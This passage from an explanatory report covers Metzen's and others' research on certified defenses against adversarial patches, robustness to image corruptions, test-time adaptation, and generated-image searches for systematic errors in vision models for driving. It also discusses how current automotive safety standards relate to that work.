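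For driving, the averages over classes are more worrying than those over pixels. For large classes such as road, building and sky, detection certified 57% of the pixels and recovery 41%. Across all classes, the figures were 33% and 13%. Small objects, which include distant pedestrians, are fundamentally difficult according to Yatsura and colleagues, because a patch can cover them completely and then even a person could not label them.

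The method was also too slow to process camera images in real time. With five graphics processors, it took about 2 seconds per image for recovery and 4 for detection. Yatsura and colleagues suggested that detection might be preferable in practice because it preserves performance on clean images. But it raised false alerts on a fifth of the correctly classified pixels, so developers would still need a rule for deciding which alerts matter.

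### What patch certificates cover in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy has risen a great deal since BagCert. PatchCleanser, published in 2022 by researchers not involved in Metzen's work, covers parts of the image with masks, one or two at a time, chosen so that at least one mask hides any patch of the assumed size. If a classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks, no such patch can change the final answer. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy for PatchCleanser on ImageNet with 2% patches, the setting in which BagCert had reached 22.9% certified accuracy. Part of the gain comes from stronger networks, which PatchCleanser can use because it works with any classifier.

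Lyu and colleagues reported 75.5% certified accuracy for their method, which needs only one round of masks. They proved that the masks cover every patch position often enough, but not that the vote afterwards always picks the correct label, so PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure.

Good results on photographs do not always carry over to traffic signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs and could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of images with ordinary classifiers. A mask large enough to hide a patch can also hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, and signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without them. Training the classifiers on masked signs raised certified accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.0%. The method required 666 classifier runs per image, and all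 the patches were digital.

A certificate also covers only the kind of attack it assumes. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, found that two leading defenses could not certify any image against two patches that each covered 4.6% of it. Attackers can easily put up a second sticker. A single sticker can also exceed the assumed size in the image, because it fills more of the image as the car approaches. At half the distance it appears twice as wide and twice as high, so a patch that covered 2% of the image now covers 8%. A certificate for 2% patches would then no longer apply, and the car would have less time to react.

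Another gap is that certified accuracy describes clean test images, while the images a car receives on the road may already have been attacked. Zhou and colleagues credit Yatsura and colleagues with the idea for closing this gap. Removing a patch changes only one patch-sized region, so if a proof shows that no such change can alter the prediction for the received image, that prediction must match the one for the clean original.

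PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, cannot provide this proof for any image on which a patch has fooled the underlying classifier. MRCert, the new method, gave correct and certified labels for 35.1% of such images on ImageNet, with patches covering 0.5% of the image. This figure is still low, though it is arguably the more relevant one for a fallback component.

### What carmakers need

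Wainakh, Schwalbe and colleagues (2025), in *Defenses against Evasion Attacks in the Eyes of Automotive Industry*, compared 78 defenses against requirements they derived from industry standards and the particular needs of cars. They criticized earlier surveys for sorting defenses mostly by how they work instead of by what they do for a user, and for ignoring the industry's requirements. In their view, more complex perception systems and new security standards have widened the gap between research and practice "alarmingly". Metzen and Yatsura did state what a defense should do for a car, asking for guarantees, speed and clean accuracy together. But they set no minimum values and tied their demands to no standard, so a carmaker could not tell from their paper whether 60% certified accuracy was high enough to be useful.

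Bosch had publicly described a different approach before BagCert appeared. According to TechHQ's *How Bosch is trying to solve ‘low tech’ autonomous vehicle threats*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, Bosch's technology chief Michael Bolle wanted to counter manipulated road signs with more AI. One deep-learning system would read the sign, and a second vision system, meant to imitate human visual processing, would analyze it differently. If the two disagreed, someone might be trying to deceive the car. Eponymous Pickle's *Bosch Deploys AI to Prevent Attacks on Car Electronics* (2020) dates the newspaper report to January 13, 2020. TechHQ's account does not mention Metzen, so the idea should be credited to Bosch.

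Cross-checking and certified detection both treat disagreement as a sign of an attack. In certified detection, however, at least one version of the image is guaranteed to exclude the patch. Bosch's two systems would both receive the manipulated sign, so the check works only if the sign does not fool them in the same way. An attacker who knows both systems could search for a pattern that fools them in the same way, much as the informed attackers of 2017 fooled a classifier and its detector together. A certified classifier would be a natural choice for the second system, since a patch of the assumed size could not change its prediction on the images it can certify.

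## 2021 to 2024: natural image changes and errors on rare subgroups

### Shape, texture and degraded images

While working on patches, Metzen was last author of two papers in 2021 on common corruptions such as fog and sensor noise. One tested the idea, from Metzen's 2019 job advertisement, that networks are fragile partly because they rely too much on texture.

Other researchers had trained a network on photographs repainted in the style of paintings, which leaves an object's outline mostly intact but makes its texture useless as a clue. The network then relied more on shape and also coped better with noise and blur, and people usually concluded that the reliance on shape had caused the improvement. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) suggested that repainting also makes the training images more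 varied, and that this alone might explain the improvement.

To separate the two explanations, Mummadi and colleagues trained the same kind of network on different versions of photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. Some versions used edge maps, which are line drawings that keep an object's outline and remove its texture. The networks also trained on ordinary photographs, and all classified about 87% of clean photographs correctly. The researchers measured reliance on shape with 100 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They measured robustness as average accuracy over 15 corruptions, each at five strengths.

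| Training images | Classified by shape (of 100) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 71.6 |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0 |

A network trained on edge maps relied on shape about four times as often as one trained only on photographs, but did slightly worse on corrupted images. The most robust network relied on shape fairly little. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that varied training images produce the robustness and that reliance on shape is mostly a byproduct. They extended the experiments to 200 classes and larger networks. For common corruptions, this is good evidence against the part of Metzen's 2019 explanation in which he blamed texture.

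In another experiment, they started with a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only its normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers. Training these few settings on blurred images raised accuracy on such images from 43% to 77%. The network had evidently already learned features that remain useful under blur but gave them too little weight.

### Adjusting a network after deployment

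This suggests that a system could retune its network when conditions change, but nobody labels the images a car records on the road. In *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021) therefore developed a way to adjust a trained network using only unlabeled images. They argued that there are too many kinds of degradation for developers to prepare a network for all of them during training.

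The method treats the network's own answers as provisional labels and adjusts the normalization layers so that the network becomes more confident in them. An earlier method called TENT did this by minimizing entropy, a measure of uncertainty. But the entropy of a prediction hardly changes once the network is nearly certain, so TENT learns least from the answers that are most likely to be right. One version of the new method instead minimizes

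loss = −log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the network gives its preferred class. The loss is about −2.2 at p = 0.9 and −4.6 at p = 0.99. It keeps falling as p approaches 1, so confident answers continue to influence the adjustment.

A network can also become confident by giving the same answer to every image. After five passes over very low-contrast images, TENT's accuracy was 1.3%, versus 5.4% for the unadjusted network. Mummadi and colleagues prevented this by adding a term that rewards the network for spreading its answers over the classes. With this term and the new loss, accuracy on the same images was about 51%.

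At the highest corruption strength, the method raised the accuracy of a standard ImageNet network from 2.4% to 41.5% on one type of noise and from 24.4% to 63.5% on fog. For a network already trained for robustness, adaptation raised average accuracy over all corruptions and strengths from 58% to 68.6%, although an improved version of TENT did about as well. Mummadi and colleagues also placed a small network in front of the classifier, and this network learned to undo some of the damage. It raised accuracy from 44% to 64% on noise that replaces individual pixels.

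These are large gains, but the experiments were easier than driving. The researchers adapted the network to one corruption at a time and reset it before the next, whereas on the road, rain and glare can overlap and change within a minute. They also rewarded predictions spread evenly over all classes, which suits ImageNet but not a street with many cars and few ambulances. On clean photographs, adaptation lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. If a car's network keeps changing, the maker's tests from before the sale no longer describe the network in use.

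### Every subgroup, however rare

Adaptation needs a batch of images with the same problem, so it cannot help with a single unusual scene. In 2023, Metzen turned to finding such weaknesses before deployment. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) wrote that a model for a safety-critical use must work reasonably well on every subgroup of its operational design domain, with no catastrophic but avoidable failures on any of them, "regardless of how rare the subgroup might be". This is probably the clearest statement of Metzen's standard, since Metzen is first author.

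The reason for ignoring rarity is that it can change, as with the umbrellas in the rainy city. The requirement does not demand perfection, however, because it covers only avoidable failures. Metzen and colleagues expressed this as

excess risk = classifier's average error on the subgroup − lowest error any classifier could achieve there

If a picture is too dark for anyone to tell a van from a truck, the second term is large and the failure does not count against the classifier. They could not calculate this term in practice, so they chose classes that people can easily tell apart and assumed it was close to zero.

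Testing a model on every subgroup requires images of each one. Some earlier methods look for groups of errors in a labeled test set, but a subgroup that is rare in the training data is usually rare in the test set too. Others have a person guide a search through large collections of unlabeled photographs, which becomes expensive if developers want to test many models regularly. Metzen and colleagues instead generated the missing images.

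### How PromptAttack works

In their method, PromptAttack, experts first describe the operational design domain as a list of properties, called semantic dimensions, and the values each can take. In the main experiment, the pictures were supposed to show minivans, and the dimensions were viewpoint (4 values), size (4), color (13), weather (6) and background (15). Each combination of values is a subgroup, which gives 4 × 4 × 13 × 6 × 15 = 18,720 subgroups.

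Testing all 18,720 subgroups would take too long, so PromptAttack uses combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering. It selects subgroups so that, for any three dimensions, every combination of their values appears at least once. For example, orange, snowy and forest must occur together in some selected subgroup, but not necessarily with every size and viewpoint. This leaves 1,230 subgroups, which is close to the smallest possible number, since color, background and weather alone have 13 × 15 × 6 = 1,170 combinations.

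The program then writes a sentence describing each selected subgroup, such as small orange minivans seen from the rear in front of a snowy forest. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generates 16 images from each sentence. This makes 19,680 images instead of the 299,520 needed for all subgroups.

Finally, the classifier under test processes the images, and PromptAttack ranks the subgroups by median error, where an image's error is 1 minus the probability given to the correct class. It can also rank them by the probability of a particular wrong class, such as snowplow. Using the median keeps a few badly generated images from determining the ranking. But it can also hide a real problem, because a classifier that fails on a third of a subgroup's images may still have a normal median error if it does well on the rest.

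The selection includes only 6.6% of the full combinations. PromptAttack can therefore miss an error that occurs only when four or five properties coincide, even though the method is meant to serve a requirement about every subgroup.

### Planted errors, snowplows and people

A method for finding a classifier's systematic errors is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which errors the classifier has. Metzen and colleagues therefore tested PromptAttack on errors they had planted. They built a classifier that distinguishes cars from trucks and added a hidden rule that made it likely to misclassify cars with one combination of color, type and background as trucks. They did this for 20 combinations and had PromptAttack rank all 100 possible subgroups each time. With at least 16 images per subgroup, the subgroup with the planted error ranked at or near the top. Two newer versions of Stable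 Diffusion gave clearly worse results because they often applied the requested car color to the background too. The test shows that PromptAttack can find an error that fits its list of properties, but not how well it finds errors that don't match the list.

They also checked whether naming the properties was necessary. When they asked only for "a car", some of the 100 subgroups made up less than 0.01% of the 40,000 images. When they named the properties, each subgroup made up at least 0.5%, compared with 1% under an equal split.

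They then searched for real errors in five ImageNet classifiers. VGG16 labeled 25% of the images of the small orange minivan, seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, as snowplows, while the newer ConvNeXt-B mislabeled only 1% this way. Metzen and colleagues took this difference as indirect evidence that the images really show minivans. A third classifier labeled 300 of 1,000 such images as snowplows, but changing only the color, only the size, or only the weather and background did not mislead it. The suggested explanation is plausible: snowplows are more often orange and in snow, and a rear view hides the plow.

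Image software had previously labeled Black people as gorillas, and Metzen and colleagues also searched two other classifiers for similar errors. For some subgroups, up to 25% of the generated images of people received a higher score for "ape" than for "human". The most affected subgroups were mostly old African men in one classifier and mostly young Arab women in the other. These results point to a serious fairness problem, but they do not show how often the classifiers would output "ape", because the comparison left out thousands of other classes, some of which may have scored higher than both.

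### Sixteen real photographs

To check whether the snowplow error also occurred outside generated images, Metzen and colleagues searched a large collection of internet pictures for the best matches to the description and filtered them by hand. ConvNeXt-B labeled 6 of the remaining 16 images as snowplows, and VGG16 labeled 8.

This confirms that the error also occurs in photographs, which matters most for a weakness found with generated images. But it casts doubt on the error rates. VGG16's rate was 25% on generated images and 50% on real ones, and ConvNeXt-B's was 1% and 38%. The small sample does not explain the gap, because six errors in 16 pictures would be practically impossible if ConvNeXt-B's true rate were 1%. The gap may arise because the search picked the closest matches rather than a random sample of orange minivans in snow, and those matches may be unusually hard. The generated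 minivans may also look more typical than real ones. In either case, a developer who relied on the generated images would have thought ConvNeXt-B almost free of this error.

The generated images also do not always match their descriptions. In the examples Metzen and colleagues published, some images requested as rear views are side views, images requested with people in the background often show none, and the word "lightning" mostly produced well-lit scenes. The images of old African men with long hair looked so alike that the error probably affects a narrower group than the description suggests.

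Metzen and colleagues acknowledged three limits of the method. If most images generated from a description do not show the requested object, a correct classifier will appear to fail, and only a person looking at the images can reliably detect this. Some groups of images, such as those with a certain spatial layout, are hard to describe in words. If the image generator cannot depict some group of people, PromptAttack cannot reveal that a classifier performs badly on that group.

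### Controlling the position of a car

Text prompts are a particular problem for driving, where the exact angle and distance of an object matter. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen found that Stable Diffusion did not reliably turn a car by 50 degrees when prompted to (*Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, 2023). They wrote that finding and removing systematic errors can be a precondition for using object detectors in automated driving and robotics.

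SCROD divides the work among several models. It cuts a car out of a real photograph, generates a copy in a chosen color and uses another model to turn the car to a chosen angle. It then sets the car's size and position and either leaves a plain background or generates a scene around it. This lets developers change one property at a time.

Small changes to a scene had large effects on what a detector recognized. One detector labeled a purple coupe on a foggy street as a suitcase in all 16 images. When Boreiko and colleagues turned the car by 10 degrees, the detector got all 16 right. The same detector labeled a purple SUV on a foggy beach as a bus in all 16 images, but recognized it as a car in 13 of 16 when it appeared about twice as large. For a braking system, mistaking a car for a bus is much less serious than mistaking it for a suitcase, since the vehicle should stop for a bus as well.

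On plain backgrounds, average error rates over all subgroups ranged from 7% for the best of five detectors to 59% for the worst. Boreiko and colleagues took these averages as a sign that detectors handle the generated images well. The 7% supports this, but the 59% could mean either that the worst detector has many weaknesses or that it performs poorly on generated images in general. Their more convincing argument was that many errors affected only one detector, which would be unlikely if the images themselves caused them.

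SCROD shows only one car at a time. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, extended it to scenes where one car can partly hide another. Their method, BEV2EGO, starts from a plan of the road seen from above, calculates how the cars would look from the camera and generates the surroundings. They made nine images of each of 1,200 scenes and scored how badly each detector missed the cars, from 0 (best) to 100.

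The detector with the best standard benchmark score, YOLOv5x6, scored 46.3, worse than the 34.0 of a Faster R-CNN version with a clearly lower benchmark score. Boreiko and colleagues concluded that developers should test detectors on their weakest subgroups instead of relying on averages. But both scores are averages, so the comparison mainly shows that the ranking depends on the test images. YOLOv5x6 may also have been at a disadvantage because it had trained on larger images than those in the examples. The individual scenes are better evidence for their conclusion. In one, a small detector gave a partly hidden blue car a 32% probability of being a car, and this fell to 0% when the car in front hid slightly more of it.

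They also compared the generated scenes with 600 images made by cutting cars out of real photographs and moving one in front of another. Hiding more of a car had a similar effect in both kinds of scene, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. This result is more reassuring than the 16 minivans, but it concerns only one property. They could not check angle, color or background in the same way because no suitable set of real images existed.

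By 2024, Metzen described the job at Bosch mainly in terms of this work. The résumé from that year lists the current research as "making Deep Learning Perception Safe by Model Auditing on Synthetic Sensor Data". After moving to Aleph Alpha, Metzen summarized the same position more broadly as "Model Auditing and Robust Training and Architectures". The earlier wording therefore reflects what was new in 2024 and is not evidence that Metzen had given up on robust training.

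### Have such searches become a condition for deployment?

Metzen and colleagues predicted in 2023 that methods for finding systematic errors could become a prerequisite for deployment in many fields. The road vehicle standards of 2026 only partly support this prediction.

The standard closest to their concern is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's specification or performance is inadequate. A detector that labels a car a suitcase is one example. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it would not cover the same failure caused by an attacker's sticker. Carmakers therefore have to deal with malicious and natural failures under separate rules, although Metzen had treated both as symptoms of one defect.

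ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for AI, with clauses on checking datasets for safety problems, testing AI components, and virtual versus physical testing. But according to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and change too quickly for detailed requirements. Developers are instead supposed to build an assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the AI in their particular vehicle is safe enough. Results from PromptAttack or BEV2EGO could be part of that evidence, but this approach does not require any particular search.

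Both documents may still change. ISO marked the AI document for revision in February 2026, and a new edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July.

Binding rules are moving in a similar direction. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence. A related proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, and for monitoring after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relied on the safety case instead of a single performance threshold.

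Manufacturers thus have to show that they looked for dangerous weaknesses, but they have considerable freedom in how to look. ISO 21448 aims for the absence of "unreasonable risk", and risk ordinarily depends on both how often a hazard occurs and how severe it is. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a failure on a very rare kind of scene is acceptable, provided the scene stays rare wherever the car is sold. Metzen and colleagues would still want the failure fixed if it is catastrophic and avoidable.
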